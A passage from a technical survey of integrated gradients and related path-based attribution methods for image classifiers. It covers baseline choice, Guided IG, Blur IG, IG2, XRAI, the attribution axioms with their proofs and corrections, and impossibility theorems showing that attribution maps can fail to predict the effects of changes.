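| Random noise | A few, at random | The map changes with each draw |
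| Training images | Those that happen to match the training image | The training image contains objects of its own |

A common fix is to average the maps for a black and a white baseline. In a linear model, this gives exactly the map for a mid-grey baseline, so the blind spot moves from black pixels to grey ones. Real networks are not linear, so a grey pixel's two attributions may not cancel completely, but they can still partly cancel. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee compared many baselines in 2020, including blurred images and two kinds of noise. Zhuo and Ge (2024) conclude in *IG2* that researchers still don't agree on the best one.

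Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) compared baselines in *Guided Integrated Gradients*. They scored each map on how well it separated the pixels of an object that people had outlined from the rest of the image, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ImageNet photographs classified by an Inception network, integrated gradients scored 0.655 with a black baseline, 0.667 with the average of black and white, and 0.689 with the average of two random baselines. The order reversed for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, where the same baselines scored 0.833, 0.824 and 0.791.

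These scores measure plausibility. For comparison, a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, scored 0.610 on the same ImageNet photographs. Its margin over chance was about 70% of the margin that integrated gradients achieved with a black baseline.

Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, averages the maps computed with many training images as baselines. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), it does this because integrated gradients assumes a baseline with no information about the class, and a black image can carry such information. The attributions add up to the model's score for the input minus its average score for the training images. The user needs access to suitable training images, and the map depends on which ones the software samples.

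Zhuo and Ge tested this on ImageNet with baselines from other classes. Agreement with human outlines rose from 0.536 for a black baseline to 0.666. On photographs of faces, it fell slightly, from 0.705 to 0.698. They explain that the averages remain noisy because a training image has no particular relation to the input, so the comparison picks up every difference between the two pictures. When they shifted a handwritten 1 and compared it with images of a 7, the highlighted area did not follow the stroke that distinguishes the digits.

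### How noise gathers along the path

Integrated gradients often highlights scattered pixels in the background. Kapishnikov and colleagues traced part of this noise to the method's straight-line path from the baseline to the image. At most points on the path, the full gradient was about ten times as large as its component along the path. For one photograph, the model's score barely changed after the first 30% of the path (α = 0.3), but the gradient stayed large for the rest of it.

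Suppose the score has levelled off, and two background pixels each move by 0.01 in the next step. If their gradients are 50 and −50, the step adds 0.5 to one pixel's attribution and subtracts 0.5 from the other's, while the score stays the same. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients along the path tend to correlate, so these errors accumulate rather than cancel, as they might if the gradients pointed in unrelated directions. Completeness still holds throughout, so the recommended check does not reveal the noise.

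### Blur IG and Guided IG

Blur IG, which Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan proposed in 2020, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the input and sharpens it step by step. Broad shapes appear first and details later, and the user no longer has to choose a baseline colour. The method only works for data that can be blurred, such as images.

Blur IG's attributions still seem to add up in pixel coordinates, although Sarpong and Commey write that they don't. Every image on the path is an array of pixels, so the general path formula guarantees completeness relative to the blurred image. The method does give up the equal treatment of interchangeable pixels, because two pixels can match in both the blurred and the sharp image but change differently in between if their neighbours differ. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, also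 found that the maps tend to emphasise an object's outline, where sharpening changes the pixels most.

On the human outlines, Blur IG scored slightly higher than integrated gradients for Inception (0.662 against 0.655) and slightly lower for a ResNet (0.663 against 0.669). Its advantage was larger on Open Images, a second collection of photographs, where it scored 0.619 against 0.557.

Guided IG, the method that Kapishnikov and colleagues propose, adapts the path to the network:

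1. Compute the gradient at the current image, starting from the baseline.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, pick those with the smallest absolute gradients, for example the lowest 10%.
3. Move only those pixels towards their values in the input, and add each one's gradient times its movement to its attribution.
4. Repeat until every pixel has arrived.

Step 2 picks the smallest gradients, which avoids adding large gradients from irrelevant pixels while the score is unstable. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly say it picks the steepest.

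The rule can also give relevant pixels no attribution. Suppose the coat counts double in the husky example, so the score is min(1, a + 2b), again with both strengths going from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives the face 1/3 and the coat 2/3. Guided IG raises the face first because its gradient is 1, lower than the coat's 2. The score reaches 1 when the face reaches full strength, so the face gets all the attribution and the coat, though it is stronger evidence, gets none.

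Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest limiting such detours with anchors, which force the path to return to the straight line at fixed points. With one anchor halfway, the face and the coat in this example get 0.5 each, and more anchors bring the result closer to that of integrated gradients. On retinal images, Guided IG scored 0.619 without anchors, well below the 0.833 of integrated gradients, but 0.863 with 20 anchors. On ImageNet with Inception, it did best without anchors, at 0.712 against 0.655.

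"Guided Integrated Gradients: An Adaptive Path Method for Removing Noise" also includes a test that doesn't rely on human outlines. A path that starts at an image, passes through two random points and returns to the image should give every pixel an attribution of 0, on average over all possible paths. Over 10,000 such paths, Guided IG's mean squared error was between 19% and 28% of that of integrated gradients, depending on the network. However, the test favours any method that produces small attributions, so a map of zeros would get a perfect score.

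Guided IG takes longer because each step depends on the gradient from the previous one, so the steps for a single image cannot run in parallel. It keeps completeness and, according to a proof in its paper, treats interchangeable pixels alike for a given network. It loses linearity, the property that the map for a weighted sum of two models is the weighted sum of their maps, because each model can produce a different path. Pixels also move only from their baseline value towards their input value, so black feathers still receive no attribution with a black baseline.

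### IG2: a baseline built from another class

IG2 changes both the path and the baseline. The user picks a reference image from another class, and the software repeatedly adjusts the input so that the network represents it more like the reference. If r(x) stands for the network's representation of an image x, meaning the outputs of its second-to-last layer, each step moves the image by

−(η/W) × ∇‖r(x) − r(x_ref)‖

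where η is the step size and W rescales the gradient. The adjusted images form the path, and the last one serves as the baseline. The attributions come from the usual path formula, so a pixel needs both a gradient in the class score and a movement towards the other class to get much credit.

Zhuo and Ge illustrate the benefit of the IG2 path with the score max(a, b − 1) at a = b = 3. On a straight line from zero, a is always the larger term, so b receives no attribution, even though the score would still be 2 if a were 0. The IG2 path leads to a = 0 and b = 1 instead, and b receives part of the attribution.

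On ImageNet, IG2 agreed with human outlines more closely than integrated gradients did (0.805 versus 0.536). Zhuo and Ge also restored pixels in order of attribution and measured the area under the curve of the class's probability, which was 0.656 for IG2 and 0.476 for integrated gradients. When they instead deleted the most important pixels first, so that a lower area was better, IG2 and expected gradients performed almost identically (0.115 and 0.116).

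Most of the gain in plausibility may come from the baseline. In an experiment on images of faulty silicon wafers, replacing the black baseline with the IG2 baseline while keeping the straight path raised the outline score from 0.732 to 0.845. Also switching to the IG2 path raised it only to 0.849, but increased the score for restoring pixels from 0.842 to 0.898.

The method needs about 20 times as many gradient calls as integrated gradients, because it must build the path and usually averages over about 10 references. The choice of reference also changes the map. References from similar classes made the maps less noisy for photographs with distracting objects, but made the map less complete for an object on a plain background.

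Zhuo and Ge describe the final image as a counterfactual that stays close to real data, but the optimisation only reduces the distance between two representations and does not enforce this. The procedure closely resembles the one that produces imperceptible adversarial changes, but it does not limit the size of the changes, so the baseline may contain the kind of hidden signal that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about. IG2 also depends partly on how the network is built, because two networks with identical outputs can have different second-to-last layers and therefore different paths.

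### XRAI: from pixels to regions

XRAI, a 2019 method, groups the attributions into regions without changing the path. It divides the image into segments of similar appearance, adds up the attributions inside each one and ranks the segments. Adding them up largely cancels positive and negative noise within a segment and reduces the influence of a few extreme pixels. The ranked regions suit someone who wants to choose part of an image to edit.

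Summing pixel attributions over segments that don't overlap preserves the total, so completeness holds for regions. However, XRAI's map doesn't show where the evidence lies within a region, and two interchangeable pixels can get different values because they belong to different segments. XRAI needs as many gradient calls as the maps it starts from, which use both a black and a white baseline by default. The segments depend only on the image, so if the network uses only a dog's nose and the segment covers the whole head, XRAI highlights the head.

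Kapishnikov and colleagues found that grouping the maps of integrated gradients with a black baseline raised the Inception outline score from 0.655 to 0.765, about the same as Grad-CAM's 0.761. A second test revealed only the highlighted parts of an image and measured how quickly the class's probability recovered. With black and white baselines, grouping raised that score from 0.499 to 0.736, close to Grad-CAM's 0.739. Both tests tend to favour connected regions, the first because people outline whole objects and the second because a connected region looks more like a photograph than scattered pixels do. On retinal images, where the relevant lesions are tiny, grouping lowered the outline score from 0.833 to 0.793.

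### Path methods from 2025 and 2026

Salek and Enguehard's Geodesic Integrated Gradients bends the path around areas with large gradients. For images, the software starts with the straight line and optimises the path to avoid large gradients while staying close to that line. Because a pixel can leave its baseline value and return to it, black jets can get credit even with a black baseline. Salek and Enguehard report that the method clearly beat the others on both of their measures in removal tests with a ConvNeXt network on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. The optimisation takes extra time for every image, and the user has to set how strongly the path avoids large gradients relative to staying near the line.

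They also propose a stronger form of completeness, in which the absolute attributions must add up to the absolute change in the score. They claim that the ideal version of their path always satisfies this requirement, but the linear score F = a − b is a counterexample. Going from (0, 0) to (2, 1), every path attributes 2 to a and −1 to b. The absolute values add up to 3, but the score changes by only 1. The requirement is also undesirable here, since b does count against the class. Attributions that cancel can make maps noisy, but they can also reflect real evidence for and against a class.

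Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight line but start from random points along it and average the results. They prove that, with uniform sampling, this is equivalent to multiplying the gradient at each point by α, and that it reduces the variance from gradient noise to a third. But the attributions also shrink. In a linear model they halve, while the typical size of the noise falls only to about 58% of its original value, so the noise grows relative to the signal. The weighting also emphasises gradients near the end of the path, where saturation is most likely. In the original two-region example, each region gets 0.125 instead of 0.5, so the attributions no longer add up to the difference in output from the original baseline.

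Spectral Integrated Gradients, by Kim and colleagues, restores broad structure before fine detail. It uses singular value decomposition to write the grid of pixel differences between baseline and input as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. The path adds the strong patterns first, with some overlap so that the image changes smoothly. The method preserves completeness, and if rotating or mirroring an image doesn't change the network's score, the map rotates or mirrors with it. It loses the more general guarantee that any two interchangeable pixels get equal credit.

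Kim and colleagues compared it with earlier path methods in a test that adds pixels in order of attribution, then removes them in the same order. The score is the area under the confidence curve for adding minus the area for removing, so higher is better. These are the results for ResNet18:

| Method | ImageNet | Pet breeds | Flower species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.104 | 0.238 | 0.122 |
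| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.379 | 0.177 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.546 | 0.263 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| IG2 | 0.182 | 0.382 | 0.019 |
| EIG, a path through a generative model | 0.150 | 0.342 | 0.187 |
| SAMP, a path found by random search | 0.288 | 0.466 | 0.275 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.521 | 0.253 |

The new method did best on ImageNet, but Blur IG beat it on pets, and both Blur IG and SAMP beat it on flowers. It came first on all three datasets with the two other networks in the study, VGG16 and InceptionV3. It took 1.21 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for integrated gradients.

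The gains from older fixes did not always carry over. IG2 improved on integrated gradients for ImageNet but scored far below it on flowers with all three networks. Kim and colleagues used random references, but Zhuo and Ge also did so by default, so that choice alone doesn't explain the poor flower results. EIG keeps the images along the path close to realistic ones, yet it scored about the same as the straight-line path. Unrealistic intermediate images may matter less than critics suppose, or the generative model may have been too crude to help.

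Kim and colleagues also retrained the network after removing the pixels with the highest attributions, using the small images of CIFAR-10. With half the pixels removed, accuracy fell to about 30% for their method, lower than for any competing method. Their maps placed the highest attribution inside the labelled object in 66.9% of cases, compared with 64.8% for Blur IG. They acknowledge that these results don't guarantee faithfulness and that a fixed black baseline remains a limitation.

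Newer variants include *FRInGe* (2026), which defines the path in the space of probability distributions rather than images, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). The comparison by Kim and colleagues covers only convolutional networks designed in 2014 and 2015, so it doesn't show whether the same ranking holds for vision transformers.

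## What the axioms prove and what they leave open

The ranking of path methods changes from one dataset to the next, so tests on images have not settled which map is right. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted such tests when they designed integrated gradients. With every test they could think of, they could not tell whether a poor result came from a method that divides the credit badly, a model that behaves oddly, or an image that the test had made unnatural. They also distrusted hand-drawn boxes around objects, since a network can also use the surroundings, such as the leaf that integrated gradients highlighted in their photograph of a cabbage butterfly.

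Researchers have turned to axioms, which are properties that any sensible attribution method should have. A proof can show that a method satisfies an axiom without running a network on any images.

### The six axioms

In the table, F(x) is the class score of image x, x′ is the baseline, and A_i(F) is the attribution of pixel i.

| Axiom | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If x and x′ differ only in pixel i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then A_i(F) ≠ 0 | A pixel that changes the score on its own gets some credit |
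| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | If F never varies with x_i, then A_i(F) = 0 | A pixel that the model ignores gets no credit |
| Implementation invariance | If F(z) = G(z) for every image z, then A_i(F) = A_i(G) | Two networks with the same outputs get the same map |
| Completeness | Σ_i A_i(F) = F(x) − F(x′) | The attributions add up to the change in score |
| Linearity | A_i(aF + bG) = a·A_i(F) + b·A_i(G) | The map of a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their maps |
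| Symmetry preservation | If swapping pixels i and j never changes F, and x_i = x_j and x′_i = x′_j, then A_i(F) = A_j(F) | Interchangeable pixels with equal values get equal credit |

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) points out that implementation invariance is pointless as a condition on functions, since two networks with the same outputs are the same function. It is meaningful only as a condition on the algorithm that computes the attribution map.

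The plain gradient and gradient times input break sensitivity (a) through saturation, and deconvolution and guided backpropagation break it by blocking negative signals. For implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks that have the same output for every input:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

With baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1), integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both f and g. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same values for f but 2 and −1 for g, because its multipliers depend on intermediate values, and the outer ReLU's input at the baseline is −1 in f and 0 in g. This dependence also makes Rescale violate sensitivity (b). A network that computes f − g always outputs 0, yet Rescale attributes −0.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂.

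LRP's result depends on whether the software assigns a share of the relevance to constants such as the −1. If it does, the basic rule gives 3 and −1 for both networks. If it doesn't, the rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g.

| Method | Main axioms it breaks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input | Sensitivity (a), completeness | The gradient misses saturated evidence |
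| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | Sensitivity (a), completeness | They block negative signals |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | Implementation invariance, sensitivity (b) | Multipliers depend on intermediate values |
| LRP | Implementation invariance in some versions | The treatment of constants varies |
| Guided IG | Linearity | The path depends on the network |
| Blur IG, Spectral Integrated Gradients | Symmetry preservation | A pixel's path depends on other pixels |
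| Integrated gradients | None of the six | |

### Why path methods satisfy completeness

Completeness holds for any path γ from the baseline to the input. The proof takes two lines:

Σ_i A_i = ∫₀¹ Σ_i ∂F(γ(α))/∂γ_i × dγ_i/dα dα = ∫₀¹ dF(γ(α))/dα dα

= F(γ(1)) − F(γ(0)) = F(x) − F(x′)

The first line uses the chain rule. The second uses the fundamental theorem of calculus to get the score's total change by adding up its rate of change along the path.

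Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found a gap in the original proof, which assumed only that F is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1. They repaired the proof by assuming that F has a maximum steepness, as common networks do, and a gradient at almost every point of the path.

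The second assumption can fail. The score max(x₁, x₂) is not differentiable at any point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so software has to use a slope set by convention. If that convention sets the slope of ReLU at its corner to 0, integrated gradients gives x₂ all the credit when the network computes the score as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, but gives x₁ all the credit when the network computes it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Integrated gradients therefore breaks both implementation invariance and symmetry preservation in this case.

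### The uniqueness claim and its correction

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies the axioms, at least among methods that use a single path. They argued that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, and that only the straight-line path preserves symmetry.

The claim about path methods came from economics. Suppose several towns share a water system, x_i is the demand of town i, and F(x) is the total cost. A cost-sharing method divides that cost among the towns. Eric Friedman proved in 2004 that such a method satisfies completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. A path is monotone if no town's demand switches between rising and falling along it. Integrated gradients corresponds to a monotone path method that Aumann and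 Shapley described in 1974.

Friedman's theorem assumes that extra demand never lowers the cost and that no town gets a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that networks violate both assumptions, because a pixel can count against a class. Their counterexample is the score F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path runs from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and finally to (1, 0), so x₂ rises to 1 and returns to 0. x₁ gets an attribution of 1 on the second segment, and x₂ gets −1 on the third. This path method satisfies all four axioms. But every monotone path keeps x₂ at 0 and gives both features 0, so no average of monotone paths can produce these attributions.

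The four axioms allow detours like this, so they do little to limit the attributions. For the same score at input (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature 0.5. A path that circles the unit square clockwise 100 times before following that line gives x₁ an attribution of 100.5 and x₂ one of −99.5, which still add up to 1.

Detours can also violate sensitivity (a), which the 2017 paper had derived from completeness. For F = x₁(1 − x₂), one such path runs from the baseline (0, 0) through (0, 1) and (1, 1) to the input (1, 0). The score rises from 0 to 1 and only x₁ differs between baseline and input, but x₁ gets an attribution of 0 and x₂ gets 1.

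Lundstrom and colleagues restored the result by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if F never decreases along any monotone path from x′ to x. When the score is a smooth function, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. They proved this by adding a term to F that rises steeply enough to make the sum non-decreasing, applying Friedman's theorem to the sum, and using linearity to subtract the term. They extended the result to networks with ReLUs, provided that the paths do not run along creases, where the network is not differentiable. They left open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is at least an average of path methods if non-monotone paths are allowed.

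A monotone path never changes a pixel whose baseline value equals its input value. By the restored theorem, every method that satisfies these axioms therefore, like integrated gradients, gives no credit to black feathers when the baseline is black. Removing this limitation while keeping the black baseline requires giving up one of the axioms, as Salek and Enguehard do with their geodesic paths.

### Symmetry does not single out the straight line

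Symmetry preservation only applies to interchangeable pixels that have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas showed that a method can therefore use the straight line for such pixels and a curve for others. Their counterexample adds a bend that disappears when the two pixels match. A simpler path of this kind makes pixels with further to go start more slowly:

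γ_i(t) = x′_i + (x_i − x′_i) × t^(1 + |x_i − x′_i|)

Matching pixels have the same exponent, so they change together along the path and symmetry holds. The other axioms also hold because the path never reverses and doesn't depend on the network.

Lerma and Lucas would still keep the straight line unless there is a reason to replace it, since it is the simplest path that works. Guided IG, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, is a practical method using another path that preserves symmetry.

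*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025; first circulated in 2023) gives four sets of conditions that single out integrated gradients.

One set of axioms applies to methods that use a single monotone path. It combines symmetry preservation with affine scale invariance, which requires that attributions stay the same if someone changes a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusts the model to match. One can then rescale every pixel that changes along the path so that it runs from 0 to 1. These pixels now have the same start and end values, so symmetry makes them move in step and the path is a straight line. The curve above fails affine scale invariance because its exponents depend on the units.

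A second set of axioms keeps scale invariance, linearity, completeness and non-decreasing positivity, and adds proportionality. Proportionality requires each feature's share to be proportional to its value when the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is 0. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this requirement seems more natural for investors splitting a return than for the inputs of a network.

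A third set combines completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) with symmetric monotonicity. Under symmetric monotonicity, if one model's slope with respect to pixel i never exceeds another model's slope with respect to pixel j, then i's attribution per unit of change must not exceed j's. The condition also sets the attribution of an unchanged pixel to 0, so any method that satisfies it has the blind spot for black feathers. For networks with ReLUs, the set needs either non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that doesn't rely on exact slopes.

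The last set of axioms specifies how to divide credit for a product among its variables. For the score x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients divides the credit 100 to 1, in proportion to the variables' exponents. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides it equally. A continuity condition then extends the rule for products to smooth functions in general. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the 100-to-1 split equitable. But setting either variable to 0 makes the product 0, so the equal split suits a user who wants to know what removing a variable would do.

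Users can see from these results which axioms they accept by choosing integrated gradients, but not whether they should accept them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think a single best method is unlikely.

### One score, several valid maps

The Shapley value starts from the baseline, adds the features back one at a time, and credits each one with the resulting change in score. It then averages these credits over all possible orders. Each order is a monotone path along the edges of a box, so the Shapley value is an average of path methods and is consistent with the restored theorem. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley value satisfies all the axioms in their uniqueness theorem.

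Consider the score min(x₁, x₂) again, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The score rises from 0 to 1.

- Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line.
- The Shapley value averages two orders. If x₁ comes first, the score stays at 0 until x₂ arrives, so x₂ gets 1. If x₂ comes first, x₁ gets 1. The average is 1/2 each.
- The curved path from the previous section moves along (t², 3t⁴). At first x₂ is smaller, and it gets the credit for the rise from 0 to 1/3. After that x₁ is smaller and gets the remaining 2/3.

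| Method | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Curved path | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The methods behind all three maps satisfy all six axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer integrated gradients to the Shapley value for practical reasons. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than integrated gradients needs. The orders also pass through mixtures of input and baseline that may not resemble anything in the training data. Dividing the image into 49 patches largely solves the computation problem, since each order then takes only 49 runs, but the orders still pass through such mixtures.

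Changing the features doesn't show which attribution is right for x₂ either. Setting either x₁ or x₂ to 0 lowers the score by 1, so neither of the values x₂ receives, 0 or 1/2, equals the effect of removing it. Lowering x₂ from 3 to 2 has no effect, which fits the 0 better.

The min example also shows that the axioms don't require stable maps. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ at (1, 1.01) and all of it to x₂ at (1.01, 1), though a person could not see the difference in a photograph. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that networks with ReLU or max functions can produce maps this sensitive to small input changes, but that limiting how fast a network's gradient changes also limits how fast the map can change.

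### What the user still has to decide

The axioms assume a given baseline, and some attribution problems also need a rule for replacing missing pixels. Janzing and colleagues show how much attributions depend on that rule. Suppose a network's score equals pixel 1, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A neighbouring pixel 2 always has the same value, but the network ignores it. For an image in which both pixels are 1, the score is 0.5 above average, and the replacement rule determines how the Shapley value divides this 0.5 between them.

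If the software fills in a missing pixel with the value that its neighbour implies, much as inpainting does, each pixel gets 0.25. If it draws the missing pixel from its overall distribution, ignoring the neighbour, pixel 1 gets 0.5 and pixel 2 gets 0. The Shapley value satisfies Sensitivity (b) even in the first case, because it is applied to the score after filling in, which depends on pixel 2 even though the model itself does not.

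Janzing and colleagues recommend replacing a removed pixel without regard to its neighbours. This correctly measures how the network depends on that pixel, but in a photograph it combines pixels that don't belong together, so the score may reflect the network's response to an image unlike those it was trained on.

Current defenders of axioms don't expect them to remove such choices. Sarpong and Commey list five that can determine a map: what a feature's absence means, the reference image, the path, the distribution of altered images around the input, and the quantity the method passes back through the network. They want studies to report these choices, and they value axioms because a theorem about a method stays true when the dataset changes. Axioms can also explain why methods agree or disagree. They note, for example, that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule approaches integrated gradients when the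 steps are small. Disagreement is common. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings).

Sundararajan and colleagues made a stronger case in 2017, when they wrote that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the method. The noise that accumulates along the straight-line path is such an artefact, and it is compatible with all six axioms. Their best practical evidence came from a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms, which led the team to a flaw in the network's architecture. The attribution map was useful there, but the team confirmed the flaw by inspecting the architecture.

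The axioms are least useful to someone who wants to edit an image. If the baseline is the edited image, they guarantee that the edited region's total attribution equals the change in score. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (1, 0), integrated gradients gives x₂ an attribution of 1, which is how much the score drops when x₂ goes to 0. But subtracting the network's scores for the two images gives the same number without an attribution map. If the baseline changes the whole image, no axiom ties a region's total attribution to the effect of changing that region alone. Later impossibility theorems make this gap precise.

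Sarpong and Commey likewise warn against reading an attribution as the effect of an intervention, because they say this reading requires assumptions about how the data arose. They are right about claims about the outside world, but for a classifier, as Janzing and colleagues argue, it is enough to know that the inputs cause the output.

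## Proofs that a map can fail to predict the effect of a change

The axioms don't guarantee that an attribution map can predict how changing the image will affect the model's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for any complete and linear method, there are models for which the map predicts the effect of a nearby change no better than random guessing. The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values.

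### Reading a map as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution map as a hypothesis test. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether slightly brightening a pixel would raise the husky score. The answer is yes for some models and no for others, and the engineer has to work out from the map which kind of model this is. The test's sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the truth is yes, and its specificity is the probability of answering no when the truth is no. This sensitivity is unrelated to the sensitivity axioms. Both probabilities are for the model in the class on which the test does worst.

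Someone who ignores the map and answers yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule for reading the map can do better:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the question is about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough. For a question about one feature, the class only needs to include functions made of two straight pieces, which even a very small network can compute.

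### Two models with the same attribution

One feature is enough to show why the theorem holds. Let x be the brightness of a region, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first model is f₁(x) = x. The second, f₂, rises to 2 at x = 0.8 and then falls with a slope of −5, so it passes through 1 at x = 1. Two ReLUs are enough to build it:

f₂(x) = 2.5 × ReLU(x) − 7.5 × ReLU(x − 0.8)

Both models score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives x an attribution of 1 in both. But raising x to 1.1 raises f₁ to 1.1 and lowers f₂ to 0.5. Any rule that predicts the effect of raising x from its attribution alone will therefore be wrong for at least one of the models.

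Bilodeau and colleagues use the same construction to show that the map can also fail when a user wants to find spurious features, meaning features the model relies on but should ignore. In the table, f₃ has an attribution of 1 although small changes to x have no effect, and f₄ has an attribution of 0 although small changes to x have a large effect.

| Model | Slope from 0 to 0.8 | Slope after 0.8 | Attribution at x = 1 | Change in score if x rises to 1.1 |
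|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| f₂ | 2.5 | −5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| f₃ | 1.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| f₄ | 1.25 | −5 | 0 | −0.5 |

With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, so DeepLIFT and Guided IG fail here too. Linearity extends the example to images with many pixels. If we add the same function of the other pixels to f₁ and f₂, the two new models still differ only by f₁ − f₂, which depends on x alone and is 0 at both the baseline and the input. If a method is complete and linear and assigns zero to pixels that a model ignores, its map of this difference is zero everywhere, so the two models have identical maps.

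The example also shows why the baseline has to lie outside the neighbourhood. If the engineer sets x to 0, the score drops by 1 in both f₁ and f₂, exactly as the attribution predicts. But the attribution does not show how the score behaves at other values of x.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that completeness and linearity cannot guarantee that a map is right, because the class of possible models includes some for which the test fails. It doesn't show that the maps of a particular trained network are wrong. A user who knows more about the model can sometimes draw firmer conclusions from a map. Suppose the slope of a one-feature score changes by at most c per unit of x. If the input is a distance of 1 from the baseline, the slope at the input differs from the attribution by at most c/2. With c = 1 and an attribution of 1, the slope lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so a small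 increase in x must raise the score. ReLU networks have no such limit because their slope can jump, as it does in f₂.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result on wrong signs, so the problem isn't confined to the worst model. The total change in a score can reveal little about a single step. If the score took 20 independent, normally distributed steps from the baseline to the input, the sign of the total would match the sign of the last step about 57% of the time, and that of the next step beyond the input only half the time. Trained networks are more regular than that, but nobody has a general result on how much more.

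The plain gradient is an exception because it is not complete and it does reflect local behaviour. At x = 1 it is 1 for f₁ and −5 for f₂, which correctly predicts the effect of an infinitesimal change in each. It can still be wrong about a change large enough to be useful. The earlier example x + 0.01 sin(1000x) has a gradient of −9 at some points, yet raising x by 0.1 from any of them increases the score.

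Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, judge the gradient more harshly because they use a stricter standard. They call an explanation informative if the set of models that could have produced it is less complex than the set of models that give the same prediction. Complexity means, roughly, how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient at one image isn't informative, because almost any function can be reshaped in a tiny neighbourhood of that image to match the gradient. The gradient becomes informative if the model's gradients and curvature are small enough.

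Their proofs concern tabular data, and they leave images to future work. But they point out that gradients are often more readable in image classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes than in ordinary ones, which fits the theory. They also suggest that developers could certify an explanation for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. That would help an engineer planning an edit more than a map that holds at one point.

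The theorem applies less directly to regions than to single pixels. For a group of n features, the general version requires models with 2ⁿ linear pieces, so a patch of 16 by 16 pixels would require 2²⁵⁶. But far fewer pieces are enough for simple questions about a region. If the score depends only on the region's average brightness, through either f₁ or f₂, integrated gradients gives each pixel the same attribution under f₁ as under f₂. Yet brightening the whole region raises one score and lowers the other, however many pixels the region contains.

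### The experiments, and asking the model directly

The preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) includes experiments on eight datasets, three of which are image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Bilodeau and colleagues compared what the attributions implied with how the trained networks behaved near each input, and plotted sensitivity against specificity. Integrated gradients and SHAP often did little better than random guessing.

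These experiments show that the failure can occur in trained networks, but they are weak evidence about image regions. For the image datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues sampled 10 pixels and tested them individually. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and changing one of them rarely changes a classifier's output much. Bilodeau and colleagues also describe the curves only in words, without a summary number such as the area under the curve, so it is hard to say how far each method fell short on photographs.

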